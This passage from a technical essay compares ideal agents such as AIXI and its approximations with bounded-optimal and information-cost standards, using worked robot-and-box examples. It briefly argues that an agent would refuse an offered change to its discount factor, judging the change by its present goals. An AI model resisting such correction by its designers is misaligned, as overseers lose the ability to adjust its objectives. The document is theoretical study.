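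Designers can also keep the short horizon and change the rewards. In the orchard, the farmer would replant if she received part of the value of the later fruit on the day she planted. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) describes a method for learning such adjusted rewards and tests it with TD3, a standard learning algorithm that failed on the task for discount factors above 0.99. At 0.99, the adjusted rewards raised the average score from about 3,200 to 3,400. A 6% gain over five training runs is modest evidence. The adjusted rewards became harder to learn as the discount factor fell, because they had to make up for more of the future that the agent ignored.

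### Lengthening the horizon

If the best horizon depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, it should grow as the agent learns. *POMRL* (2022) finds this for agents that face a series of related tasks. More data from each task, or more weight on accurate prior knowledge, reduced the loss and raised the best discount factor.

But a short horizon can also keep an agent from learning. In the earlier box with a safe lever and a gamble, the agent tried the gamble only if its discount factor was above 5/6. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) shows a similar effect by comparing an agent that plans only for reward with one that also values information for its own sake. On two tasks that require several observations, the agents behaved identically with $\gamma = 0.9$, making about two observations on one task and six on the other. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the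 agent that valued information succeeded more often than the other, by 22 and 7 percentage points. The bounds above don't account for this effect because they treat the belief error as fixed. An agent that plans with a short horizon because its model is poor may never collect the data that would justify a longer one.

Designers could raise the discount factor once the model is good enough. A realistic agent would judge this change by its present discount factor, just as it would judge a change to its utility function by its present utility function. If someone offered to raise the farmer's factor to 0.99 before she decided whether to replant the orchard, she would expect the change to make her replant, which by her present weights would lose her about 0.7. She would refuse the offer if refusing lost her less than that.

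The weights $1/(i(i+1))$ avoid this conflict because the growing horizon is part of the agent's goal from the beginning, so its plans stay consistent. However, the horizon grows with the agent's age, whether or not its beliefs have become more accurate.

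## Should limited agents be judged against an unlimited one?

Tětek and colleagues measure every loss against an agent that calculates perfectly and instantly. No machine can do that, so an agent may have a large loss even though nobody could have built a better one on the same hardware.

Suppose that in every round a robot faces eight boxes, one of which contains a reward of 1. A screen shows a puzzle whose solution is the number of that box. The robot can test one number per second and must open a box after four seconds. With probability 1/2 it finds the right number in time. Otherwise it picks one of the four untested numbers, so overall it opens the right box with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\times\tfrac14 = 0.625$. An agent with unlimited computing power would always open the right box. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the robot's loss is 37.5 out of 100.

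### The case for the ideal

Now suppose the screen is blank, but the right box is the same in every round. Computing power no longer helps. An unlimited agent that considers all boxes equally likely still has to open boxes until it finds the reward, and loses 3.4 on average, while AIμ, which knows where the reward is, loses nothing.

An ignorant but unlimited agent therefore allows us to separate two causes of loss. Its distance from AIμ is the price of missing knowledge, and whatever a real agent loses beyond that is due to missing computation. With the puzzle on the screen, the robot's whole loss is due to computation. (The division holds only on average, because in a particular world a limited agent can beat AIXI by luck.)

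The ideal also gives an upper bound. No agent can have a higher average value than AIXI under the universal prior, however fast its hardware or clever its program. Genewein and colleagues add that the theory characterises the greatest data efficiency any intelligent system could have. But such a bound rules out very little. They list further limits from physics, logic and complexity theory, and concede that these don't easily show whether a superintelligence could, for example, cure ageing.

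### Approximating AIXI

An ideal is more useful if real agents can approach it. Hutter's proof-searching approximation, AIXI*tl*, considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per action. It performs at least as well as any such program whose value estimates are provably not too high. Running all the verified programs takes up to about $t\cdot 2^l$ steps per action. If $l$ is 100 bits, roughly the length of a twelve-letter word, and $t$ is a million, a machine that performs $10^{18}$ steps per second would need up to about 40 billion years for one action. Hutter describes AIXI*tl* as provably optimal but computationally intractable.

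In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues published MC-AIXI-CTW, which runs on an ordinary computer. It considers only trees that predict the next bit from the most recent ones, rather than all programs. One branch of a tree may use only the last bit, and another the last five. There are 458,330 such trees of depth 5 or less, but a data-compression method called context tree weighting can average over all of them in time proportional to the depth. The method gives smaller trees more weight, much as the universal prior favours short programs. To plan, the agent simulates a limited number of random futures, with more of them for actions that have done well so far.

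MC-AIXI-CTW learned tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (played with three cards), a simplified Pacman and several other games without being told the rules. In rock-paper-scissors, it faced an opponent that repeats rock after winning with rock and otherwise plays at random. The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, then play paper. On average, this gives one certain win for every three random rounds, so the best possible average score is 0.25 per round, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. *A Model-Free Universal AI* reports that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal play in this game, Kuhn poker and a small grid world, given enough computing time. In Pacman, it learned to find food and run from ghosts but didn't play perfectly.

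Hutter wrote in 2012 that it would be sensational if a single algorithm learned hundreds of 1980s arcade games by trial and error, and he thought a variant of MC-AIXI-CTW could do it. Three years later DeepMind's DQN learned 49 Atari games, but it was a neural network, not an approximation of AIXI. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, grant that universal AI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

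How closely MC-AIXI-CTW approximates AIXI is also debatable. More computing time brings it closer to the best policy for its trees, but no tree of limited depth can represent a simple rule such as "the reward comes in every round whose number is prime".

### What AIQI proves

Both of these agents predict percepts and then plan. AIQI, which Yegon Kim and Juho Lee presented in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, predicts only how much reward will follow each action. Its target is the discounted reward over the next $H$ steps,

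$$R_{t,H} = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k},$$

rounded down to one of $M$ levels. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward, except that with a small probability $\tau$ it acts at random.

AIQI can't check a prediction about the next $H$ steps until those steps are over, so it uses $N$ predictors that take turns, with $N$ at least as large as $H$. By the time a predictor's next turn comes, AIQI knows the result of that predictor's last prediction.

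Kim and Lee prove that for any tolerance $\varepsilon$ and suitable settings, the agent's value eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\,\big(V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_\nu(h_{<t})\big) \leq \varepsilon.$$

Here $\pi$ is AIQI's policy and values lie between 0 and 1. The result holds with probability 1 on the histories AIQI itself produces, in every environment $\nu$ of the class. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the theorem's conditions allow a random action at most once in 10,000 steps on average. They also require 10,000 reward levels, a horizon of 917 steps and 1,307 predictors, each predicting once every 1,307 steps. The theorem puts no limit on how long convergence takes.

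It also requires every predictor to give some weight to the true distribution of AIQI's future rewards. Since these rewards depend on what AIQI will do, the agent faces the grain-of-truth problem. Kim and Lee solve it with reflective oracles, so doing without a model of the environment doesn't make the agent computable.

Like other asymptotically optimal agents, AIQI can satisfy its guarantee even after falling into a trap. If one of two levers permanently breaks the box and $\tau = 0.0001$, AIQI has a 63% chance of pulling that lever by accident within 20,000 steps.

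AIQI can also fail to learn from somebody else's behaviour. In a simplified version of Kim and Lee's example, a player goes left or right twice. Right followed by right gives a reward of 1, right followed by left gives 0, and starting with left gives 0.3 whatever comes next. AIQI watches a clumsy player who, after starting right, goes right again only 15% of the time. The average observed reward for starting right is therefore 0.15, so AIQI prefers to start left. AIXI would learn from the same data that right followed by right always gives 1, and would play that.

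Kim and Lee compared a practical version of AIQI with MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the grid world, with eight runs each. AIQI did better for the same computing time because it doesn't have to simulate futures. To keep the runs short, they stopped MC-AIXI-CTW after 10,000 steps and gave it fewer simulations than usual in the grid world, while AIQI ran for 100,000 steps. The practical version also sets $N$ equal to $H$, which the proof doesn't allow, so these results show that predicting rewards takes little computation but don't test the theorem.

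### The end of a scale

Genewein and colleagues use universal AI as the endpoint of a scale of intelligence. Human-level AI, on their definition, matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time. Universal AI lies beyond both. It is the agent with the highest Legg-Hutter score, or weighted average reward over all computable environments. (Shane Legg is also one of the report's authors.)

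They stress that AIXI is a learning algorithm, not a trained system, so a fair comparison with a language model would require giving AIXI the same training data. A specialised algorithm may still win on a narrow benchmark, but AIXI eventually does better as the range of tasks grows.

Their argument that present methods may lead far up this scale also relies on AIXI. A network trained to predict huge amounts of text can be seen as a limited approximation of Solomonoff's predictor, and designers can add planning to it, as AIXI does. Genewein and colleagues call such arguments neither complete nor conclusive. They also note that brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power to improve their scores steadily, so an agent's place on the scale is a poor guide to how much computing power the next step would need.

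The scale is meant as a rough guide. Genewein and colleagues say they don't use the score literally and don't need exact thresholds because intelligence forms a continuum. But scores don't always form a continuum. Leike and Hutter use a mixture that makes the score depend almost entirely on the first action. Under that mixture, every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, so calling an agent halfway to AIXI would make no sense.

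### A relative ideal

Because results like this depend on the universal machine, or programming language, behind the prior, Leike and Hutter call AIXI a relative theory of intelligence. On their view, each universal machine has its own ideal agent, so a loss relative to AIXI is incomplete unless the machine is specified.

Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice. They suggest training an approximate universal predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible, so that the bias comes from the data rather than from a programming language. This makes the standard more relevant to our world, but also dependent on which sources people find interesting.

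The objection doesn't affect the bounds of Tětek and colleagues, because their ideal agent knows the true environment and doesn't need a universal prior. Leike and Hutter's only criticism of that standard is that one has to know the environment in advance. An engineer who wants to measure the loss of an actual system has to find the correct $\kappa^*$, which a theorem can simply assume.

### The best program for a given machine

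In 1995 Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed judging an agent by what its hardware allows. They distinguish a policy from the program that produces it, since many policies have no program that runs fast enough on a given machine. For a machine $M$, a bounded-optimal program is

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}_M} V(p, M, E),$$

where $\mathcal{P}_M$ contains the programs that fit on $M$, and $V$ is the value that $M$ achieves in the environments $E$ when it runs $p$. The value takes delays into account, because the world keeps moving while the program calculates.

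The robot that tests four numbers and then guesses is bounded-optimal, so its loss by this standard is zero, even though it opens the wrong box in three rounds out of eight. A wasteful program that tests two of the numbers twice gets only 0.375 per round, which is 0.625 less than an unlimited agent gets. The hardware accounts for 0.375 of that loss and the program for the other 0.25. An engineer can recover the 0.25 by rewriting the program, but she needs a faster machine to recover the rest.

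Imitating the unlimited agent can make a limited agent perform worse. A program that opens a box only when it is certain of the solution gets 0.5 per round, because half the time it has no answer when the four seconds are up.

Finding the best program is usually too hard, and any small change to the machine may change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, for some fixed $k$ and all sufficiently hard problems, the program running on a machine $k$ times as fast does at least as well as the best program running on the original machine. A program that always wastes half its tests meets this standard with $k = 2$.

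Bounded optimality still requires choosing a set of environments $E$. If $E$ contains only one environment, the best program may just store the right answers for it. To reward learning, $E$ has to contain many environments, and someone has to decide how much each one counts, which is another form of the problem of choosing a prior.

The new standard also does not remove the deterioration that Tětek and colleagues found. If $V$ is the discounted value at the start, even the program that fails forever after 459 good steps is almost bounded-optimal.

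### A price on information

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun (2013) put the cost of deciding into the objective. Their agent has a default way of acting, $p_0$, which costs nothing, and it pays for departing from it. It chooses the probabilities $p$ of its actions to maximise

$$\sum_a p(a)\,U(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)},$$

where $U(a)$ is the utility of action $a$ and $\lambda$ is the price of information. The formula has the same form as free energy in thermodynamics. The solution is

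$$p^*(a) \propto p_0(a)\,e^{U(a)/\lambda},$$

so the agent prefers better actions but sometimes takes worse ones. If information is nearly free, it almost always picks the best action. If information is very expensive, it keeps to its default.

For the eight boxes, let the default be a random choice and let $\lambda = 1/3$.

| Way of choosing | Expected reward | Cost of information | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
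| Always at random | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Best compromise | 0.742 | 0.335 | 0.407 |
| Always the right box | 1 | 0.693 | 0.307 |

The best compromise replaces AIXI as the standard. By this measure, the agent that always opens the right box has a loss of 0.1, because it uses more of its budget to be certain than the certainty justifies. An agent that acts with probabilities $q$ has a loss of $\lambda\sum_a q(a)\ln\big(q(a)/p^*(a)\big)$. An ε would then measure how far the agent is from the best use of its budget, rather than from perfect choice.

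The weakness of this approach is that it measures information, not computation. Picking the right box out of eight requires $\ln 8$ units of information whether the screen shows its number in plain digits or as a puzzle that takes a year to solve. The weight $\lambda$ on information can represent a task's difficulty, but someone has to set it separately for each task, and the theory doesn't derive it from the machine.

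### Intelligence without an unlimited ideal

Pei Wang, who designed a reasoning system called NARS, rejects the unlimited agent as an ideal. He defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to one's environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has limited capacity, must respond in real time and must be open to experience that contradicts any of its beliefs. AIXI begins with insufficient knowledge, but it always has enough time and memory, and its class of hypotheses is fixed, so it falls outside the scale of intelligence under Wang's definition.

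Suppose one robot notices that the puzzles resemble earlier ones and learns to test the most likely numbers first, which raises its success rate from 0.625 to 0.8. Another has a faster processor, solves every puzzle by testing all the numbers, and never changes. The second robot earns more, but only the first shows intelligence in Wang's sense, which is making the best use of the knowledge and resources a system has at the moment. An agent's distance ε from a perfect agent does not measure how well it does this.

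Wang's definition describes the situation of every real machine better than AIXI does. But it does not give the designers of a delivery robot a number for how much they could lose if its map is slightly wrong. They can ask that question without believing that a perfect robot is possible, just as an engineer can calculate an engine's losses relative to a frictionless one.

In *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence*, De los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib (2026) draw on Wang's definition and list universal AI and bounded-optimal agents as separate designs. They point out that each theory's results are proved within its own formulation, and that no common framework relates the theories. They propose category theory, the mathematics of how structures fit together, as a shared language. Their working paper mainly covers the architecture of agents, so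 it doesn't yet offer a way to convert a loss under one standard into a loss under another.

### Where does ε come from?

A more specific objection to Tětek and colleagues is that their ε, which limits an agent's errors, isn't connected to processor speed, memory or the time available. In the box puzzle, we can derive the error from the robot's limits. If it can test $n$ numbers and there are $b$ boxes, with $n$ less than $b$, it opens the right one with probability $(n+1)/b$. With four tests, it fails 37.5% of the time for 8 boxes and 99.5% of the time for 1,000. Because the same robot's error rate can range from near zero to near 100% depending on the task, a single ε has to cover the hardest task the agent will ever meet, which may make the bound worthless.

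The robot's errors also vary from round to round. It loses either nothing or the full reward in each round, and 0.375 on average. Tětek and colleagues concede that a fixed limit on errors is a very simple model, and that more realistic models might treat large errors as less likely or less frequent than small ones. They defend studying the worst case because it shows whether a guarantee is possible at all, which matters most for powerful systems. They say the details of the model probably matter over short and medium times, but many realistic models should behave similarly in the long run, with the agent still diverging exponentially if nobody corrects it, though this needs verification. They also write that the analysis would be significantly different for fully random models, and suggest studying Ortega's.

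A simple calculation with Ortega and Braun's formula gives the reply some support. Suppose an agent chooses between two successors that are equally likely under its default. One works perfectly forever. The other works perfectly for $k$ steps and then earns nothing, which makes it worth $100 \times 0.99^k$ less. With $\lambda = 1/3$, the agent practically never chooses the faulty successor if the failure comes after 200 steps. If it comes after 459 steps, the probability is about 5%. If it comes after 1,000 steps, the agent chooses the faulty successor almost half the time, because discounting makes the loss too small to shift the choice much from the default. So an agent whose errors are random can also install a program that will fail completely.

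As with ε-optimizers, this happens only if the successor stays in control. An agent that chooses again at every step by the same rule will almost certainly replace the faulty program well before the failure. How the errors are distributed therefore matters less than whether anyone re-examines the choice.

Tětek and colleagues also ask whether an agent that knew about its own limits would be more reluctant to modify itself. In their model this knowledge might not help, because the same errors would affect the agent's reasoning about them. In Ortega and Braun's model, the designers can build the reluctance into the default, which the agent can follow without penalty. If the default gives the faulty successor a probability of only 1 in 1,000, the agent installs it at most that often, however far off the failure is. But if the agent gets 1,000 independent opportunities to install such a successor,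 the chance that it does so at least once can still reach 63%.
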